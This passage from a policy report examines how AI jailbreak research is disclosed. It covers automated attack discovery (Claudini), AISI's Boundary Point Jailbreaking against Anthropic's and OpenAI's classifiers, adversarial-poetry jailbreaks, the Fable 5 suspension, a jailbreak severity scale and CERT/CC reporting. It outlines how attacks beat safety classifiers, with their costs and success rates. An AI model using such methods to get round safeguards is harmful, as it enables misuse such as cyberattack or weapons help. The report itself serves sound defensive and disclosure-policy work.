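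Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. Their set-up let an agent learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a human researcher tries out half-formed ideas and studies why they fail. With more freedom or a more capable model, an agent might find new principles too.

Defenders can automate their research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. However, the agents searched the literature before proposing a method, so this does not show that they can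 do without published work.

Public benchmarks made that study possible, just as public attacks made Claudini possible. Restricting the publication of attacks would therefore also keep them from automated defenders, unless the defenders received them through managed access. Defending is harder than attacking, though. An attacking agent needs one method that works and can measure its progress precisely, while a defending agent has to protect the model against attacks that do not exist yet without making it less useful.

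### The case for releasing Claudini's code

Panfilov and colleagues released all the attacks their agent discovered, along with working versions of the older algorithms and the code for testing them. They saw limited potential for serious misuse because the new algorithms were not a large jump in strength and worked only when the attacker could read the target model's internal calculations. They argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes about them, so publishing helps people build defences, while staying silent helps only attackers "who would find them anyway".

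The requirement for internal access gives closed models some protection, but GCG had the same requirement, and its strings still worked on several of them. The protection is weaker when a company puts an open-weight classifier in front of a closed model. An attacker could download the classifier and use a private computer to prepare an attack on it, where no one can see the failed attempts or ban the account. Panfilov and colleagues note that such an attacker may already have a jailbreak for the closed model behind the classifier.

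Publishing an attack algorithm helps attackers who could not build it themselves or would not take the trouble, so the claim that silence only helps attackers goes too far. Secrecy does not stop other attackers, who would find the weaknesses anyway. The size of each group is uncertain, but AI agents are moving people from the first group to the second, which makes the argument for release stronger than it was for GCG.

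A more specific objection is that the library gives anyone who wants to repeat the process with a newer agent a convenient starting point, because the skilled work of collecting more than 30 algorithms, making them run under the same conditions and ranking them is already done. The library is equally convenient for defenders. Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should at least withstand attacks of this kind, and a small university group could hardly meet that standard if it had to rebuild the library first.

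The paper's societal impact statement does not mention notifying OpenAI or Meta in advance. Notice might have helped them with the next versions of their open-weight models and would have delayed the paper by a few weeks at most. AISI gave such notice for its own attack algorithm that year and left the code out of the published version.

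## Boundary Point Jailbreaking (2026): an attack algorithm published in part

In February 2026, a month before Claudini appeared with its code, AISI announced an attack algorithm called Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) but kept the code private. BPJ automatically finds text that gets harmful questions past a developer's classifier. Unlike GCG, which needs access to a model's internal calculations, BPJ needs only an account that can send a very large number of requests.

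### What the attack achieved

AISI tested BPJ on two of the best-defended systems in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that reads requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers and had fully beaten them only once. To measure BPJ's success, AISI asked questions about biological misuse that were not used in the search, then checked the answers for specific technical details.

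| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's GPT-5 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $330 | About $210 |
| Queries | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
| Average score | 25.5%, or 68% with basic prompting techniques | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with the same techniques | 94.3% |

Without the attack, the score on Anthropic's system was zero. The jailbreaks were universal, even though AISI found them using only a few questions. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had worked under these conditions. OpenAI knew of none that had beaten its classifier without starting from human-written attacks.

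The costs in the table are for running the finished program, which AISI had spent months developing. Anthropic's reward programme, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, gives a better idea of what the output is worth. Anthropic confirmed to AISI that BPJ would have met the programme's standard.

AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary user who set off the classifier so many times would probably lose the account long before the search finished. An outside attacker would therefore need a supply of accounts, which the $330 does not include. BPJ also defeats only the classifier. To get past the model's own refusal training, AISI added a basic jailbreak found by a person, which it says is much easier to find. Anthropic had built its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with less time and smaller budgets, and they may still do that well.

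### Notice, replication and redaction

AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about BPJ at least six weeks before publication, which is close to CERT/CC's usual 45 days. AISI already had a working relationship with both companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that AISI and its American counterpart had tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

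Both companies replicated the attack with AISI. This makes the result more credible than most redacted findings, since neither company wanted its classifier to fail. According to the announcement, both had developed specific measures against BPJ by the time BPJ was published. The paper mentions only "active mitigation efforts". Neither gives a figure for how well the measures worked, so the embargo may have ended with only a partial defence in place.

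Few researchers would get this much cooperation from developers. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the companies dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to fix problems, and don't guarantee that they will act.

The public paper explains BPJ's central idea, analyses mathematically why it works and includes a full example from a simple test setting. AISI left out the code, significant details of the algorithm and the text that beat the commercial classifiers. The announcement gives outside researchers no way to request this material. FAR.AI also redacted its report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, but offers the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers.

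The two replications provide some of the independent checking that Maple and colleagues want for withheld evidence. But anyone else who wants to test a new defence against BPJ has to rebuild the algorithm first.

### Watching engineers try to rebuild it

AISI tested its redaction by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the algorithm from the public paper. It concluded that anyone attacking a real system would need to do substantial further research and development. This was a better check than the bird flu papers received in 2012, when the experts in Geneva had to judge, without a test, whether a knowledgeable scientist could fill the gaps.

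The paper's impact statement leaves out how many engineers took part, how long they had, how far they got and whether AI agents helped them. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the redaction delays an attacker by two weeks or a year, because a failed attempt shows only that the work takes longer than the engineers had.

A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce BPJ, even with AISI's help. Someone working from the paper alone would presumably need longer, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could pay for months of skilled work. The test is therefore good evidence that the redaction stops casual readers and slows down experts, but not that it would stop a determined expert.

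The result may also go out of date quickly. In the Claudini experiments, agents took a few days to build stronger attacks from a library of published ones. Those agents started with working code, which BPJ's readers do not have. Still, a more capable agent might fill gaps that AISI's engineers could not. AISI could repeat the test with each new generation of agents to learn when the redaction no longer offers protection.

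### The reasons for publishing

AISI argued that publication would do more good than harm, partly because the flaw has no simple patch. BPJ exploits basic properties of classifiers, and many organisations use classifiers for purposes other than stopping jailbreaks. AISI could not have warned them all privately, which is a good reason to announce that the weakness exists. However, the claim about patching is true only of the classifier. The developer can still ban accounts or watch for suspicious patterns, and AISI thinks some changes to the classifier itself could make the attack slower and more complicated.

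AISI also thought that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar approaches, because the central idea is a natural one. The paper partly supports this by comparing BPJ to a 2018 attack on image recognition systems, but its stated reasons include no evidence that attackers were close. Anthropic pays firms to search criminal markets and private forums for jailbreaks. In a risk report that same February, it said the firms had found no universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers since May 2025, though it admitted that they might not have had access to the right places.

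The claim that attackers are close to finding BPJ is in tension with the claim that it is hard to rebuild. If skilled attackers had nearly found it, the redaction would do little to hold them back, but if they were still far away, the paper may have given them a useful start. Both claims can be true if the idea is easy to think of but hard to make work. In that case, the most skilled attackers learned little from the paper, and the redaction kept a finished tool from everyone else.

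That position seems reasonable, but it leaves out capable engineers who had not thought of the idea or had doubted that it would work. They now know that it beat two of the best classifiers in use, and roughly what it cost to run. Critics of the horsepox paper also worried that proof of success would encourage others to try.

AISI's advice to defenders is a stronger reason to publish. A classifier that judges each request separately cannot detect that one user has already failed 100,000 times, so AISI recommends monitoring many requests together. A company can follow this advice without knowing how BPJ works, so AISI could have published only a page of advice with the test results and the two companies' confirmation. The fuller paper lets other researchers examine the reasoning and look for better defences. Whether that benefit justifies the extra help to attackers depends largely on how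 hard it is for them to work out the redacted details.

### What the companies did next

In January 2026, around the time AISI gave notice, Anthropic introduced a new version of its classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute and screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's answers. The earlier system screened only the answers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that human testers made 198,000 attempts on the new defences over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That is impressive against human testers, but BPJ made more than three times as many queries against Constitutional Classifiers. AISI's announcement gives no result for the new version.

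Anthropic's February risk report is less reassuring about monitoring. The company had planned to review past conversations with slower, more accurate classifiers, partly to spot jailbreaks already in use. It later made this a lower priority because it had not found the results "actionable enough". Such reviews differ somewhat from what AISI recommended, but both methods can catch what a classifier misses at the time. The public version of the report also leaves out some safeguards, so Anthropic may have been doing more than outsiders could see. Anthropic acknowledged that fixing privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped.

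OpenAI's later defences are closer to AISI's advice. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may face closer review, restrictions or a ban. OpenAI presents these as general defences against misuse, so it's unclear how much BPJ influenced them.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips. The best jailbreak it found at first let an attacker complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards, and 0% after repairs. The 0% result covers only that jailbreak, not the search method that produced it, and OpenAI planned to keep searching after the release.

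AISI also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected to find more like them. AISI's testers could see the classifiers' decisions in real time, the exact wording of the rules and the reasoning of the model that enforced them. An ordinary attacker sees none of this, so the tests show that weaknesses remained but don't measure how quickly an outsider would find them.

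Nobody outside these organisations can tell whether the specific measures against BPJ work. As of late November 2026, none of the later red team posts listed by UK AISI mentioned the attack in its title.

### Did BPJ make jailbreaks easier to find?

CNAS wrote in June that BPJ had begun "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". As evidence, it pointed out that AISI had since found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and one for Claude Fable 5 within hours. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

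These cases don't establish the claim. CNAS gives no evidence that AISI used BPJ in either case. Six hours is also not clearly faster than the roughly seven hours AISI had reported for a biology test in December 2025, though the two tests are hard to compare. Even if BPJ sped up the later tests, AISI had the complete algorithm, so AISI's speed doesn't show what someone could do with the redacted paper.

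CNAS also suggests rating jailbreaks partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce them. Its scale puts openly published prompts at the top, above openly published techniques. That order makes sense on the day of publication, but the technique may matter more a year later.

### Adversarial poetry: secret prompts, public idea

Three months before AISI's announcement, Icaro Lab published a much simpler attack and withheld a different part of it. Icaro Lab is a collaboration between Sapienza University in Rome and DexAI, an AI ethics organisation. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2025) reported that models often answered harmful requests written in verse.

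The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. They also had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark into verse, which raised the share of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%. This automated version resembles a general attack algorithm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 handwritten poems, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 10% and GPT-5 nano to none. These percentages are not comparable with BPJ's because Bisconti and colleagues counted any answer that went along with a harmful request as unsafe, even if it contained few useful details. AISI checked for specific technical content. Bisconti and colleagues also relied mainly on AI models to judge the answers, although people checked a sample.

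The paper replaces the real poems with a harmless one about baking a cake. The researchers told WIRED (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025) that the originals were too dangerous to share, and that they were being cautious because the attack was "probably easier than one might think". In *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, Landymore quotes Prandi describing the poems as something "that almost everybody can do".

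If almost everybody can write such a poem, withholding 20 of them protects very little, because the valuable part was the idea, which the paper's title gave away. Keeping the poems private may have helped slightly, since the handwritten ones worked better than the automatic ones and a tested prompt saves an attacker effort. AISI also published its main idea, but making BPJ work takes skill and time, so the details it withheld would have been much more useful to an attacker.

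Withholding the poems also prevents outsiders from checking whether each one asked for something dangerous, and whether the verse made the difference. Schneier argued in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on the blog Schneier on Security, that the researchers should release their data. A reader of the blog pointed out that one critic had dismissed the paper as marketing, a suspicion that is harder to answer while the evidence stays private.

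According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, Icaro Lab contacted every company before publication, but only Anthropic replied, saying that it was reviewing the findings. Before AISI published, two companies were replicating its attack and working on defences. Icaro Lab published with only Anthropic's acknowledgement, even though its attack needed no technical skill and affected far more companies than AISI's.

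The lab's next paper, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026), added a form of managed access. It withholds the prompts and the models' answers and describes the jailbreak template only in general terms. Researchers can ask for more, but the lab decides each request "solely at our discretion", without an outside committee like the one that reviews applications for the restricted protein data. According to the paper, the description is enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the set-up while limiting how widely the technique spreads. But it can only keep other people from reproducing the set-up if the missing parts take professional skill to fill in, and by Prandi's own account, writing the poems did not take such skill.

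## Claude Fable 5 (2026): a jailbreak report that took a model offline

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for it. Anthropic took the model offline for nearly three weeks. The jailbreak seems to have been much narrower than BPJ, which had beaten the classifiers of two leading companies in February without prompting a similar response. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Amazon jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity.

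### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic gave it classifiers that blocked more harmless requests than those on any of its earlier models. In the month before release, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

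The Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government within days of the model's release. According to CNAS, officials also heard that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

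The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

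Dutch officials had used export rules to control a paper about bird flu, but the American directive restricted the models and not the report describing how to get past their safeguards. It protected people only from misuse of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it took both models away from everyone using them to defend their own systems.

Weeks of negotiation followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise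 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fortune's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift.

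Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and also thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer both sides had chosen.

The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed the controls. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, he also wrote that he hoped the company would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a news digest, reports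 that officials first tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Unnamed people familiar with the government's thinking told reporters that the "crux of the issue" was how lightly Anthropic took the risk.

Sacks's claim and Anthropic's account may describe the same conversations. A source at the company told Axios that chief executive Dario Amodei and other staff spoke to the administration after hearing that the controls were coming. They argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. An official who wanted a fix could have taken this as a refusal, while Anthropic thought there was little to fix. Anthropic blocked the technique with a new classifier within about two and a half weeks, but that does not prove it could have done so in the three days between the model's release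 and the directive.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence, and it suggests that the results in the report were not dangerous. It is less informative about what else the technique could have produced. Weaker models might find the same easy bugs, but the same prompts could lead Fable 5 to harder bugs that those models would miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no test on harder targets. The comparison also doesn't cover the jailbreaks that other companies reportedly found.

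Anthropic describes the Amazon technique as involving only routine defensive work, but the list of uses it published in July puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The safeguards therefore seem to have let through exploit code they were supposed to stop, even if an attacker could have got it from a cheaper model.

Later tests favoured Anthropic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, even though the Commerce Department had issued the directive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's tests, while an attacker could spend less than $300 to break either of the two models that failed. FAR.AI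 tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result is weaker evidence about the version the government restricted.

Anthropic had argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new leading models. FAR.AI's results suggest that some of Anthropic's competitors would have had more trouble meeting that standard. But a jailbreak matters more on a model with exceptional hacking skills, so the government had some reason to hold Fable 5 to a stricter standard than less capable models.

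The pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator separately claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, calls this jailbreak "alleged". The claimed jailbreak was different from both the technique in the Amazon report and the one that Pliny withheld in July. On 30 June Anthropic said, without naming Pliny, that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor.

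Even a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as real could be hard to classify. According to Anthropic's documentation, which CNAS cites, AISI quickly found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that at first worked only in single exchanges, and took days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. This fits Anthropic's statement only if the company did not consider AISI's jailbreak universal.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

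After the suspension, Anthropic said that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. These partners included the company whose researchers had set off the dispute. Anthropic outlined the idea on 30 June and published a fuller draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in early July. The CJS scale draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

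A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
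| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking and ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still take weeks of careful prompting. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain because the attacker needs the expertise that the model was supposed to provide in order to pick out the few good ones.

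The grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives a level:

| Level | Severity |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

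The draft gives some grounds for raising a jailbreak's level. A single output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, may be dangerous enough to need a response even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The developer may be unable to fix the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may become much more dangerous when combined with others that are still unfixed.

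*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A prompt that gets a model to give an ordinary tutorial explanation of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0, because other models could do the same things. An official who believed the technique could find harder vulnerabilities would rate its capability gain higher, so the two sides would still disagree. Using the scale would at least have pointed to a useful test, trying the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models could not find. It could not have settled who should run the test or whose result should count.

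### The same technique before and after publication

Suppose a research group develops an attack algorithm that gets a model to help with many kinds of cyberattack and saves expert hackers a lot of time. The group tells only the model's developer. The algorithm is scored on capability gain (*G*), breadth (*B*), ease of weaponisation (*W*) and discoverability (*D*). Because a trusted reporter is keeping the method confidential, *D* is zero and the total is *G* + *B* + *W*. Suppose this total puts the algorithm at CJS-2.

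The group then publishes the whole method. Publication doesn't make the algorithm more powerful, so *G*, *B* and *W* stay the same, but *D* rises to its maximum. Suppose the new total reaches CJS-3. If the algorithm exploits something basic about how classifiers work, the developer may have no quick fix, and the grader can raise the level again, to CJS-4.

| | Confidential | Published in full |
|---|---|---|
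| *G* + *B* + *W* | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| *D* | Zero | Maximum |
| Calculated level in this example | CJS-2 | CJS-3 |
| Level after an increase for lack of a quick repair | CJS-3 | CJS-4 |

The lack of a fix can raise the level whether or not the method is public. Publishing a working program might also increase *W*, the score for ease of weaponisation. The draft assumes in this score that the attacker already knows the technique, and a program leaves that attacker with less work than a written description does.

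Redacted publication would probably give *D* a value in between. After AISI's paper, for instance, attackers knew the idea behind BPJ but still had to work out the missing details. A researcher could use the scale to compare how much danger different forms of release would add. The scale does not measure how much each form would help defenders, so it cannot show which is best.

The level can also fall without any repair. If free models learn to do everything the jailbroken model could do, the capability gain drops to zero and the published algorithm becomes CJS-0. But a general attack algorithm may also work on the developer's next model, which could give attackers new capabilities. Graders would therefore have to score the algorithm again for each model it defeats, and a low score today would be a poor guide to the danger of publishing a method that stays useful for years.

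If developers use the scale to decide what to fix first, the discoverability axis could give researchers who want a faster response a reason to publish. A confidential report scores lower than the same report after publication, even though the embargo is the best time to make the repair. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day deadline partly to deal with the same problem. Graders can reduce the problem by raising the level of a confidential finding, but the draft does not require them to.

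### What the scale leaves out

The scale covers only cyberattacks. Extending it to biology would take more than new examples, because capability gain is much harder to measure there. A tester can run exploit code against a copy of the target software, but nobody can safely test a model's instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. Computer checks are not enough either, since the studies of redesigned proteins found that a design could look right on a computer and still fail in the laboratory. Before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed a broader scale that would consider whether a jailbreak works across unrelated subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons, and whether it keeps working through a long conversation or a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for the second, although a model that keeps helping throughout an attack is much more useful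 to an attacker than one that answers a single question.

A different problem, according to Resilient Cyber, is that the same jailbreak can be harmless in one product and disastrous in another. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can reveal little, while a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems could damage them. The four axes don't account for this difference or for whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, although Anthropic's outline mentions active use in its example of the most severe kind of jailbreak.

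CVSS has had similar trouble. Research cited in the newsletter found that choosing which software flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. Another system, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, required an eighth of the repair work to reduce organisations' risk as much as CVSS did. Jailbreaks may differ in this respect because developers can deploy most repairs themselves. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should check CJS levels against what attackers do.

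The draft does not provide for independent grading, or say who assigns the scores or how a researcher can contest them, so it would not end the disputes over severity that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, to run it. The newsletter's author discloses having helped to found OWASP's scoring project for AI.

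*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Anthropic, proposed a rating system that also resembles CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are very similar to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A forum of developers may make it easier for companies to agree on one scale, but it does not answer the newsletter's objection.

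The levels and axes don't determine what happens to a finding after it is graded. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is of the most severe kind, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. But the draft sets no embargo and does not require a developer to warn others whose models have the same weakness. A researcher whose attack algorithm is graded CJS-3 would know roughly how dangerous the graders think it is, but not how long to keep it private or how much of it to publish.

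## Jailbreaks that work on many companies' models: where to report them

A researcher whose jailbreak works on one model can report it to that model's developer. If it works on eight companies' models, she has to find a contact at each company, some of which may not accept jailbreak reports, or find an organisation that will notify them all. Dave Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle used CERT/CC for this, which has coordinated fixes to ordinary software since the Morris worm.

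### Two notes from CERT/CC

Kuszmar found a jailbreak for ChatGPT-4o in late 2024 and struggled to report it. According to the security news site BleepingComputer, OpenAI referred him to the outside company that handles its bounties, but he thought the finding was too sensitive to share with a third party. He also tried the FBI and other government agencies without success. BleepingComputer eventually pointed him to CERT/CC, which notified OpenAI on 16 December.

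CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) came out 45 days later, on 30 January. CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT deleted the request with a warning that it broke the usage policies, but then answered it. One version worked for users who weren't logged in, so OpenAI could not have stopped it by banning accounts.

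The note doesn't include a complete prompt, but it explains the technique and mentions the conditions in which it worked best. In an ordinary software advisory, such details help users work out whether they are exposed so they can install the patch, but ChatGPT's users had nothing to install. The details were useful mainly to other developers, researchers and attackers, and how much they helped attackers depended on whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw. CERT/CC wrote that the company had mitigated it, but BleepingComputer reported at the time that OpenAI was still making improvements and could not commit to a date for a full fix.

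In March 2025 CERT/CC began telling developers about two more jailbreaks, one from Kuszmar, called Inception, and one from Liddle. Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service, and Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) rated both as low in severity on their own. The centre was worried because almost exactly the same wording worked across the services, which suggested that they shared a weakness.

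The companies received very different amounts of notice before CERT/CC published on 25 April:

| Company | First told | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 days |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No date recorded | Unknown |

CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But the note contains a statement only from DeepSeek and records that CERT/CC had received none from the other six companies it notified. DeepSeek described the finding as a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, but also includes it among the services on which Inception worked. Readers can't tell from the note which companies fixed what. The changes also applied only to the companies'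 own services, not to copies of DeepSeek's, Meta's or Mistral's open-weight models that people were already running themselves.

Researchers who approached the companies directly did no better. In May 2025 Michael Fire and Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University described a universal jailbreak that still worked on many leading models more than seven months after someone had posted its main idea online. According to Futurism, they also warned the developers but called the responses "underwhelming". Some companies never replied, and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

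### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) described techniques that worked on nearly all the major language models. He called for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale research before companies build the models into more of society.

One of his examples shows how hard it can be to know whom to tell. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), a summary of the article, recounts how he and Matthew Gore-Kormanik were playing the video game Fortnite when its talking Darth Vader gave them instructions for making napalm. Epic Games makes Fortnite, but announced in 2025 that the character's replies came from Google's Gemini. Epic could remove the character or change its instructions, but only Google could change the model. A player who came across the same problem by accident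 would probably not know that Google was involved.

In December 2026 Kuszmar complained about Anthropic in particular. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, he had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's initial public offering, he tried one of them, Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. He also said that Anthropic had not answered his reports.

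The claim rests on Kuszmar's own test, and how serious it is depends on what Claude told him. The seven jailbreaks had gotten various models to answer questions about petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment. Advice on petrol bombs is easy to find elsewhere, but accurate advice on enriching uranium would be much more worrying. Still, CERT/CC had told Anthropic about Inception some 20 months earlier, and a known prompt is the easiest kind to block. Kuszmar argued that even a basic blacklist would have worked.

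The prompts may have stopped working and then started again. A developer can reasonably mark a report as resolved when its current model refuses the prompt, then release a new model that behaves slightly differently. Unless someone reruns old jailbreaks on every new model, nobody will notice that one works again.

### What each channel accepts

A researcher with a jailbreak has several possible channels, and their terms differ a great deal. The descriptions of the companies' terms in this table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave and date from August 2026:

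| Channel | Who may report | Secrecy | Who grades severity | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks | Applicants the company accepts | A permanent agreement covering all findings | The company, by a standard that participants cannot see | Nothing without the company's consent |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No secrecy agreement | Anthropic | The findings, once the two sides have coordinated the timing |
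| Google and SpaceXAI | Anyone, through feedback tools (Google) or an email address (SpaceXAI) | No agreed terms | No published process | No agreed terms |
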